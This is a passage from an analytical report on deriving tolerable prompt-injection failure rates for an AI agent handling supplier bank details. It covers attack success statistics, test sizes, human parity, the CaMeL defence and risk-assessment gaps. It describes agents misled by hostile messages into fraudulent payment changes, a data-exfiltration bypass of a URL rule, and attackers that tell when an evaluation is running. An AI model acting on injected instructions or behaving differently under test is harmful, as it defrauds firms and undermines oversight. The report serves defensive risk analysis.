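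The centre's own experiments help explain the difficulty. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, its staff tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one the staff developed succeeded 81% of the time. If a regulator had set a limit of 15%, the agent would have passed or failed depending on which attack the tester used.

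Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to CAISI, suggests that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will probably need between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, which no current agent comes close to. It recommends stricter thresholds for agents that act without human review and names the integrity levels of IEC 61508 as a model for matching requirements to consequences.

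Their figures concern failures that occur without an attacker, and applying them requires choosing which requests to count. A software company whose 500 customers each handle 400 requests a year would have 200 failures a year at 99.9% and two at 99.999%. If the percentages applied only to the 10,000 fraudulent requests those customers receive each year, there would be ten successful frauds a year at 99.9% and one every ten years at 99.999%.

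The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity in January 2025. It lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Under the code, developers should test their systems before release. The European standards body ETSI has based its own standard on the code. Neither the code nor the standard gives an acceptable failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute studies attacks and co-sponsored the Gray Swan competition, but it is a research body with no power to approve or reject products.

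Setting a common threshold for prompt injection failures would first require a standard test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many problems in agent security still have no standard benchmark or method of adversarial testing. Aviation regulators could set a limit per flight hour because everyone agrees on what a flight hour is, but injection tests have no agreed unit.

### Thresholds for the most capable models

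Koessler and colleagues examined whether AI developers should adopt risk limits like those in other industries. They focused on the most capable models and the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They defined a risk threshold as a limit on how likely a given harm may become. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Most developers had instead defined capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things.

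They favour risk thresholds in principle because these address the harm itself. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an unwelcome result. Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, because there are few incidents to learn from. They also warn that a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and treat them as one consideration among several when deciding whether to release a model. The NRC reached a similar position on its core-damage benchmark in 1990.

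Part of the main objection is weaker for prompt injection because a firm can measure how often attacks on its agent succeed. The firm can therefore give a test result more weight than Koessler and colleagues would give an estimate of catastrophic risk, and could refuse to deploy an agent that fails the test.

Their advice on defining a threshold applies to small risks as well as large ones. The narrower the set of events a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because those events contribute only part of the total risk. American launch regulators once allowed an expected 30 casualties per million launches from each of debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three. An accounts firm that tolerates one loss a year from all kinds of fraud cannot also allow one a year from each of false bank details, fake invoices and impersonated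 managers.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set such limits, because the public bears much of the risk. Until a regulator sets limits for agents, the firms that sell and use them decide. Suppliers who go unpaid after a fraud have no say unless the firm asks them or their contracts give them one. The firm can reduce the temptation to adjust the limit or the estimate by writing the limit down before testing and having someone outside the project run the tests.

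## Deriving a threshold for one agent, step by step

The accounts office can now calculate how often it can tolerate hostile messages misleading its agent. No standard prescribes this calculation, but it borrows from IEC 61508, which derives a permitted failure rate from a tolerable number of accidents. All the inputs below are illustrative, and a real firm would have to supply its own.

### From a tolerable loss to a limit per message

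Suppose the firm can tolerate one diverted payment in ten years, or 0.1 a year. It expects 200 hostile messages a year to reach the agent, ten times the number of fraudulent requests in earlier examples, because AI has made such emails cheap to write. When a message does fool the agent, later checks (a confirming telephone call and a colleague's review) stop 90% of the resulting errors before any money moves. The highest tolerable failure rate is then

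0.1 / (200 × 0.1) = 0.005

or 0.5% per hostile message. At that rate the agent makes about one wrong change a year, and one in ten of those changes costs the firm a payment.

Without the later checks, the limit would be 0.05%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety assessments should count such checks, because a person and an AI system working together fail only when both miss the same hazard. In its example, a person who spots 80% of hazards and a tool that spots 60% together miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4), assuming their mistakes are unrelated. But a convincing fraud can fool the agent and the reviewer for the same reason. If the checks missed 55% of the changes that had already fooled the agent, as THERP's high dependence would imply, the firm's limit would fall from 0.5% to 0.09%.

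The calculation also treats all payments alike. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. This fourfold range is too narrow for an accounts office, where one supplier's invoices may be a hundred times as large as another's. To keep the expected loss per message the same for both, the firm would need a limit of 0.005% for the larger supplier. Denying the agent access to that supplier's record would be simpler.

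### Ten persistent fraudsters

Now replace the 200 scattered messages with ten campaigns a year. In each, one fraudster makes up to 100 attempts and stops after fooling the agent once. With the same later checks, the firm can tolerate one successful campaign a year, so each campaign may have at most a 10% chance of success:

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.1, which gives p ≈ 0.00105

The limit is now about 0.1% per attempt, a fifth of what it was. Nearly all of the drop comes from the larger number of attempts, up to 1,000 a year instead of 200. As long as the attempts are independent, grouping them into campaigns barely changes the limit.

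Real attempts are probably not independent. If all the agent's failures come from one campaign in 20, the agent can fail 0.5% of attempts, five times the limit, and still keep the firm's losses within its target. But a fraudster who learns from each refusal might succeed in far more than 10% of campaigns against an agent that fails only 0.1% of first attempts. The firm would therefore do better to require directly that no more than one in ten campaigns succeed within 100 attempts.

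### The provider's view

A provider with 1,000 such customers should expect 100 diverted payments a year, even if every customer is within its own limit. If the agents fail independently, that is about two a week. If the agents share every weakness and all the customers receive the same ten campaigns, one campaign a year will fool all 1,000 agents. The later checks would stop 90% of the resulting payments, and the other 100 would go to the fraudster at about the same time.

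The provider may therefore want stricter limits. To keep fleet-wide failures to one in ten years, it could let only 1% of campaigns succeed, or about 0.01% per attempt. If failures are independent, it would need 0.001% to limit the whole fleet to one diverted payment a year.

### How many clean tests each limit needs

The rule of three turns each limit into a number of test attempts, all of which must fail.

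| Target | Limit per attempt | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One office, 200 scattered messages a year | 0.5% | About 600 |
| One office, ten campaigns of 100 attempts | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Provider, one fleet-wide failure in ten years | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| Provider, one diverted payment a year in total | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

An office could run the first two tests itself, but it would need more attempts if it reused attacks. With ten runs of each attack and the correlation of 0.2 found earlier, it would need about 1,700 attempts instead of 600, and 8,400 instead of 3,000.

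A test that allows no failures also often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 600 attempts without a failure. The firm could instead make about 1,830 attempts and accept up to four successful attacks. This would support the same 0.5% limit, and the same agent would pass about half the time. The firm has to choose the number of permitted failures before it starts, or it will be tempted to keep testing until the result looks acceptable.

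Better attacks can reduce the number of tests the firm needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how strongly a clean result favours the conclusion that a system is safe rather than unsafe. Suppose an attack campaign would break 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign is as informative as passing about 4,400 benchmark prompts, if an unsafe agent would fail 1 in 1,000 of those prompts and a safe one half as many. If the campaign would break 90% of both safe and unsafe agents, its failure provides no evidence that the agent is safe. The 90% and 10% are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for an accounts agent, so the firm can't yet replace its 3,000 attempts with a single expert attack.

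The test messages must also resemble the office's own mail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that a failure rate depends on the mix of demands a user makes. For example, an agent might fall for 0.05% of crude hostile messages and 3% of tailored ones. It would then fail on 0.35% of hostile messages in an office where a tenth of them are tailored, which meets the 0.5% limit, but on 0.94% where three-tenths are tailored, which exceeds it.

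### Which input matters most

The three inputs all affect the limit in proportion, so the importance of each depends on how far its estimate could be from the true value. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the calculation for scattered messages.

| Input | First estimate | Range | Limit per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable loss | One payment in 10 years | One in 20 years to one in 5 | 0.25% to 1% |
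| Errors stopped by later checks | 90% | 14% to 99% | 0.06% to 5% |
| Hostile messages a year | 200 | 2,000 to 20 | 0.05% to 5% |

The tolerable loss matters least, though managers would probably argue about it longest. The range for later checks is wide because Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 14% of dangerous commands, while a well-run callback might stop 99% of frauds. But a firm can measure its checks by planting false changes, and it can improve them.

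The number of hostile messages is the hardest input to estimate because fraudsters choose it. They can send more when they hear that an agent has replaced the clerk, and they can practise on their own copy of the agent, where the firm can't see the attempts. If each of the ten campaigns included 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the limit would fall to 0.01%. The firm would probably do better to improve its checks than to forecast this number, since a callback works however long a fraudster has practised.

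### The limits beside people and agents

The firm now has two limits, 0.5% per scattered message and 10% per campaign of 100 attempts. It can compare them with the rates from earlier sections, but only some of those comparisons support a decision.

| Measured or estimated rate | Value | What the firm can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk skips the call and a colleague misses it (THERP) | 0.03% per request | Nothing about fraud, because the figure describes forgetfulness |
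| Person believes a fraudulent request, before the call | Roughly 2% to 20% | The clerk would probably miss the 0.5% limit |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, one attempt with a proven attack | 0.1% and 0.4% | Both are worth testing on the office's own mail |
| Gemini 4 Argon, attacked by a swarm running on the same model | 13% of scenarios within 150 queries | A fraudster who can practise may exceed the campaign limit |

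If the clerk fails on 2% of hostile messages and the later checks stay the same, 200 hostile messages a year would lead to 0.4 diverted payments, or one every two and a half years. At 20%, there would be four a year. The firm should check these figures against its own records before drawing any conclusion about agents. Even if the clerk's rate were only 2% and the other inputs were right, the firm would have less than a 2% chance of going ten years without a diverted payment. A firm with that record should therefore suspect that at least one input is too pessimistic. Perhaps fewer hostile messages arrive than it thought, or the callback is more than 90% effective. If the firm has lost several payments, it has been taking more risk than its managers say they will accept.

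The agents' rates come from tests with different tasks and attackers, so the firm can use them to draw up a shortlist but not to show that an agent meets its limits. The 720 unsuccessful attacks on three of Anthropic's models would be just enough to meet the 0.5% limit if the attempts were independent. But the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and if runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

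The table does not show that an agent is safer than a clerk, because no row comes from a test that gave both the same requests.

### The case for human parity

Human parity means letting the agent fail as often as the person it replaces. The best argument for it is that a stricter limit, however carefully derived, can lead the firm to reject an agent that would do better than its clerk. Suppose the agent falls for 1% of hostile messages and the clerk for 2%. Under the 0.5% limit, the firm rejects the agent and keeps the clerk, who loses twice as much money.

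Parity also compares the agent with practices that auditors, insurers and suppliers already accept, and regulators of automated vehicles have taken a similar approach. It has also guided a product decision. In addition to its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic examined real programming sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved each action, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Even so, these rates are closer to the comparison a firm needs than a click rate from a phishing study.

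### The case against it

An agent can cause larger losses than a clerk with the same failure rate. A clerk handles perhaps two changes of bank details a day and may have time to reconsider, while an agent could process a whole batch of false changes in minutes. An attack that works on the agent may also work against every other customer of its provider, whereas a clerk's gullibility affects only one office. Employees report roughly one phishing email in ten to the security team, but an agent may not warn anyone unless it has been told to.

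Liability also differs between a clerk and an agent. An employer can identify and retrain a clerk who was deceived, but an agent's weakness may be in a model that the firm can neither inspect nor correct, and the contract may still leave the firm with the loss. An insurance policy written for deceived employees may not cover deceived software. The firm should establish who bears the loss and whether its insurance covers it before comparing any rates.

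The human rate may also be too high to copy. Firms tolerate it partly because training does little to lower it. If a software check can cheaply prevent most of the losses, matching the clerk's failure rate is a poor reason to go without it. The human rate may differ between tasks, too. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A threshold based on how people handle permission requests would hardly constrain an agent.

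OpenAI's stated goal is to do better than the average human. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the company wants users to trust its agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

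Parity with a careful clerk works best as a minimum standard, applied to the expected annual loss from the whole arrangement, including the later checks. The firm should not use an agent that would lose more than the clerk. Even if the agent would lose less, the firm still has to ask whether it could cheaply reduce the loss further, and the provider still has to consider what happens when all its agents fail together.

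### How low is low enough

Some researchers propose much lower failure rates without basing them on a particular firm's losses. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a summary of their group's research at Princeton, call for three to five "nines" (99.9% to 99.999% accuracy) when agents work alone and the stakes are high. They argue that if failures were rarer than that, it would matter little whether they were predictable. They do not think that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

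They also give two reasons they could be wrong. Their measures involve some judgement, and although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt progress will be linear, because they expect each further nine of reliability to be about as hard to gain as the one before.

The range happens to match the calculations above, where the office's limit for campaigns is three nines per attempt and the provider's strictest limit is five. But the Princeton figures cover ordinary work, and an agent could process 99.999% of honest requests correctly and still fall for every well-made fraud. Rabanser and colleagues also allow a "discount" for tools whose output a person reviews. By the office's calculation, a check that stops 90% of errors lowers the required reliability by one nine.

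Simon Willison rejects such percentages for security. Willison (2025) points out that the standard remedy for SQL injection works every time if programmers apply it correctly, and that if they make a mistake, they can correct it and be fully protected again. He was responding to people who say that a defence which works 99% of the time is still worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. Some products advertise a 95% success rate, which he called "very much a failing grade" in web security in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

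The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports Willison. If a defence stops 99% of independent attempts, a fraudster who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. For the accounts office, 99% would miss both limits, but it may be ample for an agent that sorts newsletters, which can do little harm when it fails. Willison's comparison also sets a standard that no model can meet at present, because language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. The comparison is a stronger argument for putting the protection outside the model.

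### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The office's calculation supports this approach. If ordinary software stopped 99.9% of wrong changes before payment, the agent could fall for half of all hostile messages and the firm would still lose only one payment in ten years, so it would hardly need to know the agent's failure rate.

The governing principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Willison quotes this principle from a paper on design patterns for agents. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, applies much of it by dividing the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design works. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program that sets out every step in advance. A quarantined model reads the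 outside text and extracts what the program needs, but it has no tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse an action that would use data in a forbidden way.

In the accounts office, the planning model might write a program that reads each invoice, compares its account number with the one on file and queues the payment if they match. A fraudster's email could not add a step to that program. But if the program already includes a step that updates bank details, the email can supply a false account number, and the agent will enter it while following its plan. CaMeL's interpreter can prevent this by enforcing a rule that no account number taken from an email may enter a supplier's record without a confirmed call, but the firm has to specify that rule itself.

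Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design with five models and no such rules, in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to others. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection cut this to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed outside text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent trusted it. An extended version that keeps instructions and data separate between agents stopped every attack in 949 test cases per model.

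CaMeL also reduced the share of 112 industrial maintenance tasks that the agents completed, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The extended version lowered it by about three more points on average, and by less than one more point for the strongest two. If the accounts office saw the same 13.4-point drop, people would have to handle about 54 more of its 400 requests a year. *ToolFence* (2026) compared several defences and found CaMeL much slower than lighter ones.

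GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL. A firm that added CaMeL to that model would have completed fewer tasks for no measured benefit. It would have gained protection against attacks that the test did not include, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks in their benchmark may have been too weak. A test of this kind therefore understates the value of a design limit, because the protection comes from how the system works and does not depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

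Design limits can still have flaws. In July 2026, Willison described a rule in Anthropic's chat product that strictly controlled which web addresses the model could visit, to stop it from sending private data to an attacker. A researcher found an exception in the rule and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception. This fits Willison's point about SQL, because engineers could find and fix the mistake, whereas they cannot correct a model's 1% failure rate in the same way.

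For changes to bank details, a narrow rule is probably better, such as having software block any payment to a new account unless a confirming call is on record. This would prevent far fewer tasks from being completed than running the whole agent under CaMeL would.

### What risk assessment for AI still lacks

The office's calculation is a very small probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) examines what has to change before the technique can work for general-purpose AI. An engineer can calculate the risk of a power cut from the known failure rates of transformers and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with their own failure rates. Each new release or round of training may also change how the whole system fails.

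Under their framework, assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to possible harms, working both forwards from the capability and backwards from the harm, and write down every assumption. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the evidence rarely supports a precise figure. The accounts office would benefit from using ranges too. If it could receive from 100 to 1,000 hostile messages a year, and later checks stop between 80% and 95% of errors, the limit lies between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range around the earlier single figure of 0.5%. A cautious firm would use the lower end, which requires about 6,000 test attempts without a failure.

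*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts that found more basic gaps. Nobody has checked the predictions of AI risk models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened and records of smaller incidents are poor. Most models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified according to the report. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related. The framework for agents in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) also relies on values that experts assign, and leaves measurement to future work.

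An accounts office is in some respects better placed than the workshop, which dealt with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Attempted fraud happens often enough for the firm to count attempts, and the firm can compare its predictions with its own losses. It also has only three inputs, and it can measure the most worrying relationship between them by testing the later checks on messages that have already fooled the agent.

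One of the workshop's criticisms applies in full: a risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody has listed, so its total tends to be a lower bound, but a threshold needs an upper bound. The office's calculation covers false bank details but leaves out fake invoices, impersonated managers and new kinds of fraud. The firm could allow for this by reserving half of its tolerable loss for unlisted frauds, which would halve the limit to 0.25%.

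### Writing the threshold down

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) sets out what decision-makers should state before they rely on a test score. They should name the action they propose, the claim that would justify it, the attacker and the test budget they assume, the uncertainty they will accept, and the kinds of attack they have left out. For the accounts office, a statement of this sort might read:

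| Item | The firm's statement |
|---|---|
| Action | Let the agent change bank details for small suppliers |
| Claim | At most one campaign in ten succeeds within 100 attempts |
| Evidence | No success in 29 varied campaigns, which supports the claim at 95% confidence |
| Attacker | A named model with a fixed budget that sees only the agent's replies |
| Safeguard | Software blocks payment to a new account until someone confirms it by telephone |
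| Left out | Fraudsters who practise on their own copy, and frauds that do not involve bank details |

The 29 campaigns contain 2,900 attempts, close to the 3,000 in the earlier calculation. The item most likely to cause trouble is an attacker practicing on a private copy of the agent. If the firm thinks this is likely, it should give the test attacker a copy too and expect a worse result.

The statement also needs conditions for reopening it. Workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt a review and that a fixed calendar was not enough. For the office, a new model, a changed system prompt or a stronger publicly available attacker would each justify repeating the tests. They also concluded that an organisation should not audit a model if it works for the model's developer, so the provider's own consultants are a poor choice of tester.

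A trial period without incidents is weak evidence that the agent is safe, because fraudsters can wait for it to end. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a simulated attacker that inferred from indirect signals whether an assessment was still under way. The firm should therefore keep sending test frauds after the agent starts work, at times neither the agent nor the staff can predict. If a real fraud gets through, the firm should withdraw the agent's permission to change bank details until someone finds the cause. *The Illusion of Evaluation* likewise argues that one verified severe failure can justify action before anyone knows the failure rate.
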